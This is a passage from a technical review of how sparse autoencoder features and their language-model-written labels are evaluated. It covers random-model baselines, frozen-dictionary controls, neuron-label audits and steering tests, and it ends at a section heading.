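Heap and colleagues took the idea from the saliency randomisation tests. They first published the study in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then revised it and gave it a title about the metrics instead. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers of five versions of each model:

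- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, except that the embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token) keep their trained values
- the model at "step 0", before any training
- a noise control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token appears

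In the noise control, the word "papers" gets a different vector at each occurrence. The activations therefore carry no information about which words are in the text, so a label shouldn't help anyone predict them.

Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and took the fuzzing test for each one. On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained model and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection scores were similar. The same pattern appeared in many of the other settings, and it did not change when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

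The noise control also helps rule out a flaw in the test. Heap and colleagues based their scoring on EleutherAI's delphi software, in which Chen found that non-activating passages always have a mark in the same position. If Llama had relied on the mark's position, it would have done well on the noise features too.

The scores were not very sensitive to the quality of the SAE either. On Pythia-1B, a tiny SAE with only four active features per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, but its features scored about the same. An SAE trained on only a million tokens did score lower, especially in later layers, so the test detects some failures.

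### Where the scores did differ

Random versions of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. This fits the 2023 result from Bricken and colleagues, whose ratings clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. That reassuring result therefore may not carry over to the larger models that people now study.

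Heap and colleagues also mention a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words. The concept "serendipitous", for example, seldom comes up, and when it does, the text usually contains the word itself. A knight fork in chess is a relation between pieces and need not be rare in the same way, so a random network is less likely to already have a signal for it.

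### Token entropy

The features of random models may score well because they are simple. To measure this, Heap and colleagues looked at how many different tokens a feature responds to. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, across the examples used to write its label. The token entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit of entropy. In base 2, a feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

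In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features fire on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone does not indicate abstraction.

Entropy and the fuzzing score are more informative when considered together. In random models, features that responded to more different tokens tended to have labels with lower scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that a short label described them well even though they responded to many different tokens.

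The paper's examples show the difference. One feature from the trained 6.9B model is labeled as relating to economic development and business, and it activates most strongly on phrases such as "Economic Development Authority". A feature from the step-0 model activates on "papers", whether the text is about academic work, vehicle documents or abrasive paper.

Some labels make simple features sound abstract. In one of the fully randomised models, the strongest examples of a feature are "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama's label describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

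Heap and colleagues say that entropy is not a direct measure of abstractness. A feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" depends on context but has an entropy of zero. A feature that responds to a single word has a higher entropy if it fires on "Security", "security" and "SECURITY". Entropy separates the groups of features well, but it doesn't reliably show how abstract an individual feature is.

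### Why a random network gives readable features

Suppose the activations x at one layer are a sum of a few active features out of many:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

If the next layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + … + zₘ(Wdₘ)

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not the strengths z₁ … zₘ, so an SAE trained on Wx can find features that fire on exactly the same text as before, even though W was not learned.

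In a language model, the simplest structure of this kind is the identity of the current token. A random network still gives the token "papers" the same embedding each time, and the residual stream carries that embedding forward while each layer adds to it. This is probably why so many features of random models respond to one word. It also explains why the readable features disappear in the noise control, where no token has a consistent vector.

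Real networks also apply non-linear steps such as the ReLU, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with one hidden layer, and the data's sparse structure seemed to survive. They also gave the network plain Gaussian noise, which has no such structure, and its output was almost as easy to rebuild from a few features as the output from the structured data. Random networks may thus create some sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues do not say which effect matters more in their Pythia results.

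Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may correctly describe what a random network does, which is to preserve structure in its input. The high score is misleading only when someone takes it as evidence that training produced the feature.

### Similar scores for different features

In the saliency failures, the map stayed the same when the network changed, whereas here only the average score stayed the same. The entropy results confirm that the features were different. A closer parallel would be a study in which people rate heatmaps from trained and random networks as equally convincing, although the heatmaps look different.

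To judge a single feature by its score, we need to know how often features from random models score as high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of features from trained models and 55% from random models score above 0.8. A score above 0.8 then raises the odds that training produced the feature by a factor of only 60/55, or about 1.09. If 20% of trained features and 2% of random ones have both a high score and high entropy, finding both raises the odds tenfold.

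### A second comparison with a random model

According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought that the labelling and scoring pipeline partly explained them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar comparison in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of both the trained and step-0 versions of Pythia-1B.

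On automated interpretability, the trained model's features scored only slightly higher than the random model's. Both sets scored well above single entries of the residual stream, which Karvonen and colleagues call a notably weak baseline. They used a detection test and suggest that this may partly explain why their results differ from those of Heap and colleagues. But Heap and colleagues also found similar detection scores for trained and random models, so the two studies' detection results are not far apart. Ten of the 14 passages in SAEBench's test are random, so a judge that almost always answers no would be right about 71% of the time, which leaves less room for a gap between trained and random models to show.

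SAEs from the trained and random models differed clearly on sparse probing. This test trains a simple classifier on only the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some concept, such as a profession or a language. SAEs from the trained model did significantly better, while those from the random model did about as well as raw entries of the residual stream, or worse.

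Part of this gap comes from the models and not from the SAEs. A classifier that sees the whole residual stream reaches 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the random model has less information for an SAE to find. (The 84% is also a reminder of how much one can tell about a text from its words alone.)

The random model even scored higher than the trained one on another of SAEBench's tests. This test removes the features most tied to one class of text and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy. They designed these tests to compare SAEs trained on the same model. When the models differ, the scores reflect differences in what the models represent as well as differences in the SAEs.

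### Freezing parts of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the trained model and restricting the SAE. They restricted either the encoder, which decides when each feature fires, or the decoder, which holds the directions, and trained three such versions alongside ordinary SAEs:

- Frozen Decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns freely.
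- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder again learns freely.
- Frozen Encoder: the weights that decide when a feature fires are random and never change. Only the firing threshold and the decoder learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of training text. The headline results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features per token. (A BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.)

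According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The sparse probing score of 0.69 is from the Frozen Decoder, while the causal editing score of 0.73 is from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. The paper does not specify which baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, but it was probably the Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose score is given elsewhere in the paper as 0.88.

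| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, with 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average. No baseline matches the fully trained SAE on every measure, and the abstract's comparison uses the best baseline for each measure.

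The word "match" also overstates how well the baselines did. Korznikov and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds and tested whether the fully trained SAE was better. It was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Three runs per setting are too few to establish that the SAEs are equally good in the remaining comparisons.

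### The interpretability score

GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 features, using up to 15 of the passages that activated the feature most strongly. It then took a detection test on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

This test depends only on when a feature fires. The Soft-Frozen Decoder restricts the decoder directions, which the test doesn't measure, but leaves the encoder free to learn when each feature should fire. Its score of 0.88 therefore reflects learned firing patterns. The restriction does influence those patterns, because the encoder has to work with nearly random directions, and it is somewhat surprising that the features are still so readable.

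The Frozen Encoder is the right baseline for this score, and it does much worse than the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of its features score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE's features average 0.90. The score therefore does distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones here. Even so, a feature with a random firing rule can look convincing. The high-scoring features that Korznikov and colleagues picked out from the restricted SAEs had labels about future events and deadlines, measurements, and words for kindness. The underlying model is fully trained, so a random combination of its activations can still respond to something the model learned.

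### Sparse probing and causal editing

Korznikov and colleagues think sparse probing scores are high because the dictionaries are so large. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will track a concept by chance. SAEBench's results for the same layer support this. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 by probing entries of the residual stream without an SAE. The Soft-Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder are at about that level, and the fully trained SAE is only 0.07 above it.

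The Frozen Decoder's score of 0.69 is also partly due to the data. Its directions are drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they are more likely to be ones along which the activations vary widely. It scored 0.67 when the directions were drawn uniformly.

The causal-editing test, RAVEL, changes features and measures the effect on what the model writes. To make the model say that Paris is in Japan, the researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country but not other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the target fact and one for preserving the others.

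An edit that does nothing would get about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for a score of 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, and every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The frozen SAEs match the trained ones there only because none of them does much better than no edit. The test worked at layer 12, where the Soft-Frozen Decoder's score of 0.73 was a real success.

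That success is weak evidence that individual features are meaningful or that their labels are accurate. The test uses a trained mask to select which of the 73,728 features to transfer. The selected features only have to work as a group, and their labels are not used. An SAE could do well on the test with features that mean nothing individually, if some combination of them captures which country a city is in.

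### How random is a nearly random direction?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting direction, but it leaves a lot of room for learning. If s is a feature's starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the feature can move to

d = 0.8s + 0.6u

This vector has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its cosine similarity with s is exactly 0.8. Training can set u freely, so the learned component can have length 0.6 and make up 36% of the squared length.

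Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions in it have a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The closest of 73,728 random directions to a given target will usually have a similarity of about 0.09. If a feature starts there and moves as far towards the target as the limit allows, its similarity reaches 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996, or about 0.67. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can therefore get much closer to a real feature of the model than a random dictionary can.

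Korznikov and colleagues argue that a dictionary whose features must stay within a permitted range of their starting directions can't have found the model's own features. They calculate that the chance of an arbitrary target lying within that range of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This makes an exact match unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.67, which is below the 0.8 threshold they use elsewhere to count a feature as recovered.

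They also tried stricter limits. The table adds the Frozen Decoder with evenly drawn directions, which is the same SAE with no movement allowed.

| Minimum cosine similarity | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

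Korznikov and colleagues point out that scores for sparse probing and causal editing hardly fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, and they take this as support for their argument. The last row suggests a different reading for causal editing. Halving the learned component lowers the score by 0.05, and removing the rest lowers it by another 0.12. A small learned component seems to provide much of the benefit of learning, so the Soft-Frozen Decoder's success is weak evidence that a random dictionary would be enough. In sparse probing, the SAE with no learned component did as well as the others, so the criticism of that metric is better supported.

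They chose the limit of 0.8 because the directions in ordinary SAEs also move slowly. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions were still close to where they started. The paper reports the directions only up to 10% of training, so we don't know whether they stay close until the end. If they do, fully trained dictionaries also keep much of their random start.

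### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, and counted how many of the true directions each SAE found.

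When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a design that learns nested dictionaries of several sizes) recovered only 7% to 9%.

The gap between 71% and 8% is less serious than it looks, because the SAEs mostly found the common features. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE that finds only these common features misses most of the full set, but it finds much of what is active at any moment.

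The simpler setting, in which every feature is equally common, is therefore stronger evidence. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance there, and BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the features could be found. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data, because on real activations frozen TopK SAEs score about as close to their trained versions as frozen SAEs of other designs do. But that comparison uses the measures they say can't detect whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK also did best on a second artificial benchmark, where features are correlated. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

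## Whether a label predicts what happens when the feature is changed

Most scores described so far test when a feature fires. To find out whether a model uses a feature as its label describes, researchers change the feature while the model runs and look at the output. They can add the feature's direction (steering), remove it (ablation), or give the feature the value it had on other text.

A label usually describes only the text that activates a feature, so researchers have to decide what effect to expect from changing the feature. If a feature is labelled "years", increasing its activation could make the model write more years or treat the current word as a year. Researchers make different assumptions about this, which affects what their results mean.

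### An audit of GPT-4's neuron labels

Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues audited GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the label and on nothing else, and as a claim that the model relies on the neuron when it processes what the label describes.

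To test the first claim, the researchers drew 300 neurons at random from those whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, and they checked whether the neuron fired on it. They also searched a large corpus for words that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the label.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the text that fit their labels, and only 50% of the text that made them fire fit the labels. This gives an F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. The labels carry information, but anyone who relied on them would often be wrong, even though they were among GPT-4's best.

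Some of the errors show what the labels left out. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", and it doesn't fire on days that follow other words. Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, fires about as strongly on words such as "major" and "drastic". The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, but the second label would still be wrong under a more lenient threshold.

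### Swapping one neuron's value

For the second claim, Huang and colleagues used a procedure called an interchange intervention. For a neuron labelled "years", it works as follows:

1. They choose a task that depends on the concept and that GPT-2 XL performs correctly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
2. They run the model on a second text, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation.
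3. They run the model on the first text again, but force the neuron to the recorded value.
4. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

Write M(b) for the model's answer to the first text and M(s) for its answer to the second. With n(s) for the neuron's activation on the second text, the label passes on a pair of texts if

M(b, with n set to n(s)) = M(s)

The score is the share of each task's 256 pairs that pass. The researchers made two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. These concepts cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels.

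Changing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in this way on any task tested. This result alone is weak evidence about the labels, because the test counts only complete changes of answer. Suppose the model's output favours 2024 over 2001 by a margin of 10, and the neuron contributes 1 to that margin. Swapping the neuron's value leaves the answer the same, so the neuron scores zero even if its label is right.

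The researchers therefore also changed groups of neurons. They compared neurons that GPT-4's labels linked to the concept with the same number of random neurons, and with neurons whose activations tracked the concept in the test text. On most tasks, the neurons picked by label had about as much effect as the random ones. Those with labels about numerical expressions had more effect than random neurons, but far less than the neurons picked by activation.

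The comparison with neurons picked by activation makes the result convincing. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for about 80% of the causal effect. The test could therefore detect neurons that mattered, and GPT-4's labels mostly did not identify them. But the result doesn't carry over directly to SAE features, because a neuron may represent a small part of many concepts, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

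### Paulo and colleagues' intervention score

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next. Those contexts have no simple description, so the feature's detection score is only 0.6. Their intervention score evaluates labels that describe effects.

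For each feature, they took 40 passages and cut each one off at the first token that activates the feature. An explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, saw which next tokens became more likely in ten of the passages when the researchers pushed the feature up, and wrote a label such as "numbers". In the other 30, Gemma wrote up to eight more tokens, once with the feature pushed up and once without. A scorer then read each text and calculated how probable the label z was as a description of what the text contained an unusual amount of. The score is

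S = average of [ log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

If the log probability of "reputation" is −8 after the steered text and −11 after the normal text, the difference is 3, so steering made the label about 20 times as probable.

A strong enough push would give almost any feature a good score. The model would write the same few tokens after every prompt, and a label that named those tokens would be easy to guess. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, measured by how much the push changes the probabilities of the next token:

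strength = average of Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / p′(t) )

Here p(t) is the normal probability of token t and p′(t) is its probability with the feature pushed up. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. The researchers adjusted how far they pushed each feature until the average divergence was within about 10% of a target.

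Holding the divergence constant stops features with large effects from automatically scoring higher. But the score then doesn't reflect how much the researchers had to change each feature, and they have to change a feature more if it barely affects the output at its usual activations.

In the study's two baseline comparisons, the trained SAE's features scored higher than features from an SAE with random directions, especially under stronger pushes, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones. Neither baseline replaced Gemma with an untrained model, which is the kind of randomisation test that several saliency methods failed.

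Paulo and colleagues also report a slight negative correlation between intervention scores and fuzzing scores. The fuzzing scores were for labels written from activating text, while the intervention scores were for labels written from effects. Features with poor input labels therefore tended to have slightly better output labels, as the reputation feature does. This doesn't mean that good input labels predict the wrong effects. There was little correlation in the early layers, where all intervention scores were low, or in layer 41.

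### Labels written from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of label on both kinds of task in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They wrote output labels in two ways. The first, VocabProj, needs only the model's weights. It takes the feature's direction d and calculates

w = U × LayerNorm(d)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and U is the matrix that turns its last activations into one score, or logit, for each token. The highest entries in w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. GPT-4o mini writes a label from the top and bottom 50. The second method, TokenChange, forces the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which logits change most on average.

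Each label goes through two tests. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature raised to each of four strengths. It does the same for two other random features, with the KL divergence held equal. GPT-4o mini then reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts belongs to it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

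The researchers ran the tests on thousands of SAE features and neurons from several models. Labels based on activating text usually scored higher on the input test, and labels based on effects usually scored higher on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15 to 30 points). Labels that combined all three methods did best overall. A label can therefore be good at predicting when a feature fires but poor at predicting what the feature does.

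Even with the best labels, the judge identified the right texts only about 66% of the time for residual-stream features and 45% to 50% of the time for MLP features. Some of those correct answers were guesses. If each label either let the judge identify the right texts or left it to guess, only about half of the labels for residual-stream features, and about a fifth of those for MLP features, let the judge identify them.

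Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the output test is fairly noisy, so some of the failures may come from the steering or the judge. But taking the alternatives from random features makes the test easier. The judge could match the label "sports" to the right feature over two unrelated ones even if that feature promotes only words about tennis. Detection has the same weakness when it uses random passages for comparison.

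Output labels can also describe features that never fire on the available text. The researchers took 1,850 such features and tried about 1,600 prompts on each, some written from the labels and others made by combining tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. They found that 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features fired on at least one prompt, so many "dead" features are inactive only on a particular corpus. It is less clear that the labels were right, since only 12% of the revived features responded to a sentence written from a label. Most of the others responded to a single sampled token at the start of the text.

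### What a feature reads and what it writes

A feature can fire on text about one topic and promote another. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' examples, a feature fires on text about business and financial competition and promotes the concept of war. A label that covers both suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label for either one alone would not.

One study compared the input and output labels of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23% the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

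Liu and colleagues sorted 215 features and found less overlap between the text each feature fires on and the words it promotes. The two had the same meaning for about 29% of the features, such as one that fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". They had different but related meanings for another 64%, and no clear connection for 7%. One feature in this last group fires on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

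In the large middle group, input labels can still help predict a feature's effect. One feature in the group fires on tourism and promotes place names such as "Malibu" and "Kauai", and another fires on trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading". Language models are trained to predict the next word, and text about trucks often goes on to mention freight. For such features, the input label predicts the topic of the effect fairly well but the exact words poorly.

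*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* compares the two sides directly from the weights by checking which input tokens match a feature's firing rule and which output tokens match its direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the early layers respond to a coherent set of input tokens, but hardly any promote a coherent set of output tokens. The pattern reverses in the late layers.

The two sides look much more alike in Gemma 2, which uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. An early Gemma feature that activates on "cold" may therefore appear to promote "cold" only because the word's vector is still there. This could explain some of the similar labels in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' sample, which came from Gemma.

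The researchers checked their readings by removing features at their normal activation strength. They took 100 features per layer that each promoted a coherent set of tokens and paired each with another feature that fired at the same position and had a direction of similar length. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, removing the token-promoting feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing the other feature did. The median changes were between 0.8 and 7.1 for the token-promoting features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others. The gap is partly due to the researchers having selected directions that point towards particular tokens. Later layers could still have cancelled the effect, but they generally did not.

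Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. Some make a token attend to particular earlier tokens, and others make a token more likely to receive attention from later ones. Removing these features changed the relevant attention more than removing matched features did, with median ratios of at least 43 for the first kind and 9 for the second. A label based on the tokens that activate a feature, or on the tokens it makes the model more likely to output, could miss this role.

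### Choosing features to steer with

A label that describes what activates a feature is a poor reason to steer with that feature if its effects are different. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores based on the tokens that its direction promotes. The input score measures whether these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures whether they match what the model writes when the researchers change the feature. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the target concept.

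The first result is not very surprising, because the output score already includes a small steering test. The second is more useful, because people browsing for a feature usually judge it by the text that activates it. The study covers only single residual stream features in Gemma 2 models.

Researchers often rank features by how closely their activations track a behaviour and steer with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found this suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Features with directions close to that of a linear probe for the behaviour tended to work about equally well. One possible reason is that the SAE splits a concept across several features, and a ranking by activation picks up only some of them.

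Liu and colleagues tested whether their agent's labels help in choosing which features to steer with. They used 500 pairs from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and had a language model judge from the agent's labels and scores which features would steer well. They then plotted the average steering score against the share of pairs kept. The area under this curve was 23.2% higher than with no selection and 30.5% higher than with selection by output score.

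These two figures imply that selecting by output score did about 6% worse than not selecting at all, which doesn't fit well with *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. The comparison used only one layer of Gemma 2 2B and a fixed steering procedure, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that the benefit of the output score depends on the setup.

The agent's output labels also scored 66.7% on Liu and colleagues' own test, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The test adds up the logit increases that the label covers, subtracts the decreases it wrongly covers, and divides by the total increase. If a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "big" by 1 and lowers "fierce" by 1.2, the label "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. A broader label that also included "fierce" would score 0.63. The agent could use this score to revise its labels for up to ten rounds, while TokenChange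 had one attempt. The agent also used about 157 times as many tokens per feature as TokenChange.

### Labelled features that change behaviour

The best-known success for SAE labels comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton and colleagues forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. An arbitrary change to the model's activations would be unlikely to produce this result, so the result is good evidence that the feature's direction is related to the bridge. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does at its ordinary strength.

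Removing features can test what they ordinarily do. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and tasks that depend on the prompt. In the copying task, for example, the prompt repeats a series of random words, and the model has to give the word that followed the series the first time.

For each task, they selected the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and in nearly every version of the prompt, then removed them together at the last token. As a control, they repeated the removal 20 times with equally large sets of other features that were active about as often and as strongly. The table gives the results for a TopK SAE on examples the model had answered correctly.

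| Task | Features removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after removing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching trigger words to a label | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Two other SAE designs gave the same pattern, though the smallest drop was only 4.3 points. The controls probably fired a little less consistently, because the most consistent features were in the selected sets, but this is unlikely to explain the large differences in the table. The model clearly depends on some of these features. But the experiment doesn't show that every feature in a set matters, and it doesn't test labels, because Hoang and colleagues chose the features by how often they fired.

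### One feature with different effects

A feature can matter to the output and still have no single effect that a label could name. To study this, Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time in many contexts where it was active and recorded the change Δ in the logits of all tokens. They rebuilt the activations with the SAE in both runs, with and without the feature, so that the SAE's reconstruction errors would not count as part of the effect. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity between the changes in every pair of contexts:

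C = (1/(n(n − 1))) × Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ), over all i ≠ k

If removing the feature pushes the logits in the same direction in every context, C is 1. If it pushes them one way in two contexts and exactly the opposite way in a third, the three pairs of contexts have similarities of 1, −1 and −1, so C, their average, is −1/3.

Few features had one consistent effect. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some structure, though usually across several directions. The effects of features involved in copying and rule-following mostly had no compact pattern. An SAE feature always adds the same direction, but later layers combine it with everything else in the text.

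Output labels that name tokens are a poor fit for features whose effect depends on the prompt. A feature that helps with copying may make "enlarged" more likely in one prompt and "Tuesday" more likely in the next. TokenChange averages over prompts, so these effects would largely cancel, and VocabProj ignores the prompt. A correct label such as "copies the word that came next last time" could still score badly when the judge has to match it to text from a few open-ended prompts.

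### Why a correct label can fail

When changing a feature doesn't have the expected effect, either the label or the experiment may be wrong. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example from artificial data with known features. The researchers matched each SAE feature to a true feature without regard to sign, because a direction and its exact opposite are equally good matches. Their first steering test then pushed a correctly matched feature the wrong way. The model's output ReLU turned the resulting negative numbers into zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

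A test can also use the wrong steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the strength a feature needs depends partly on how many other features in the dictionary point in similar directions. In its example, a feature in a crowded region makes the model refuse at a much lower strength than an isolated feature does. Someone who steered both at the lower strength might wrongly conclude that the isolated feature has nothing to do with refusal.

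Removing a feature may leave the model's answer unchanged because other parts of the model contribute to the same answer. If four features each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, and that answer leads the next by 3, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, while removing all four changes it. Such cases are likely when an SAE splits one concept across several features. Measuring the change in logits, as Hoang and colleagues do, would detect a single feature's contribution even when the final answer stays the same.

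When a label fails a test, the result is more informative if another intervention succeeds in the same setup, as one did for Huang and colleagues. Otherwise, the label may be bad, or the test may have been unable to detect a good one.

### What successful steering leaves open

Suppose someone takes the vector a model uses to write the token "bridge" and adds a large multiple of it to the last layer's activations. The model will write "bridge" much more often, but this doesn't show that it ever uses that direction on its own. A steering result for an SAE feature has the same limitation when the steering strength is far above the feature's activations on real text.

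Steering also affects more than one feature. *Look Before You Steer* says that steering is never perfectly targeted, so when many directions lie close together, neighbouring features may cause part of the effect. Steering a random direction by the same amount would show how much effect a change of that size has on its own. But a random direction usually has fewer close neighbours, so steering the neighbouring features themselves would be a better control.

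A successful prediction doesn't single out one label either. If steering with a feature makes the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, the result fits "the Golden Gate Bridge", "famous bridges" and "San Francisco landmarks". To choose among these labels, a judge would have to compare them on the same steered text, or researchers would have to find prompts for which the labels predict different effects.

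The label should also predict what stays the same. Removing a feature labelled "Arabic script" should worsen the model's predictions of Arabic text but not of Russian text. The RAVEL benchmark tests both what changes and what stays the same, but it does not use labels, and SAEs with nearly random directions can score as well on it as trained ones.

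## Interpretability scores as benchmark targets

Researchers who design SAEs need to compare whole dictionaries, so they turn the scores of many features into one number. They sample some features, have a language model label them and test each label, then average the results:

dictionary score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Averaging removes most of the noise in the individual scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 of them has a standard error of 0.1/√1,000, or about 0.003. A test too short to score one feature reliably can therefore still compare two dictionaries. The passages, explainer and prompts have to be the same for both, because changing any of them can shift every score.

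### How SAEBench produces its score

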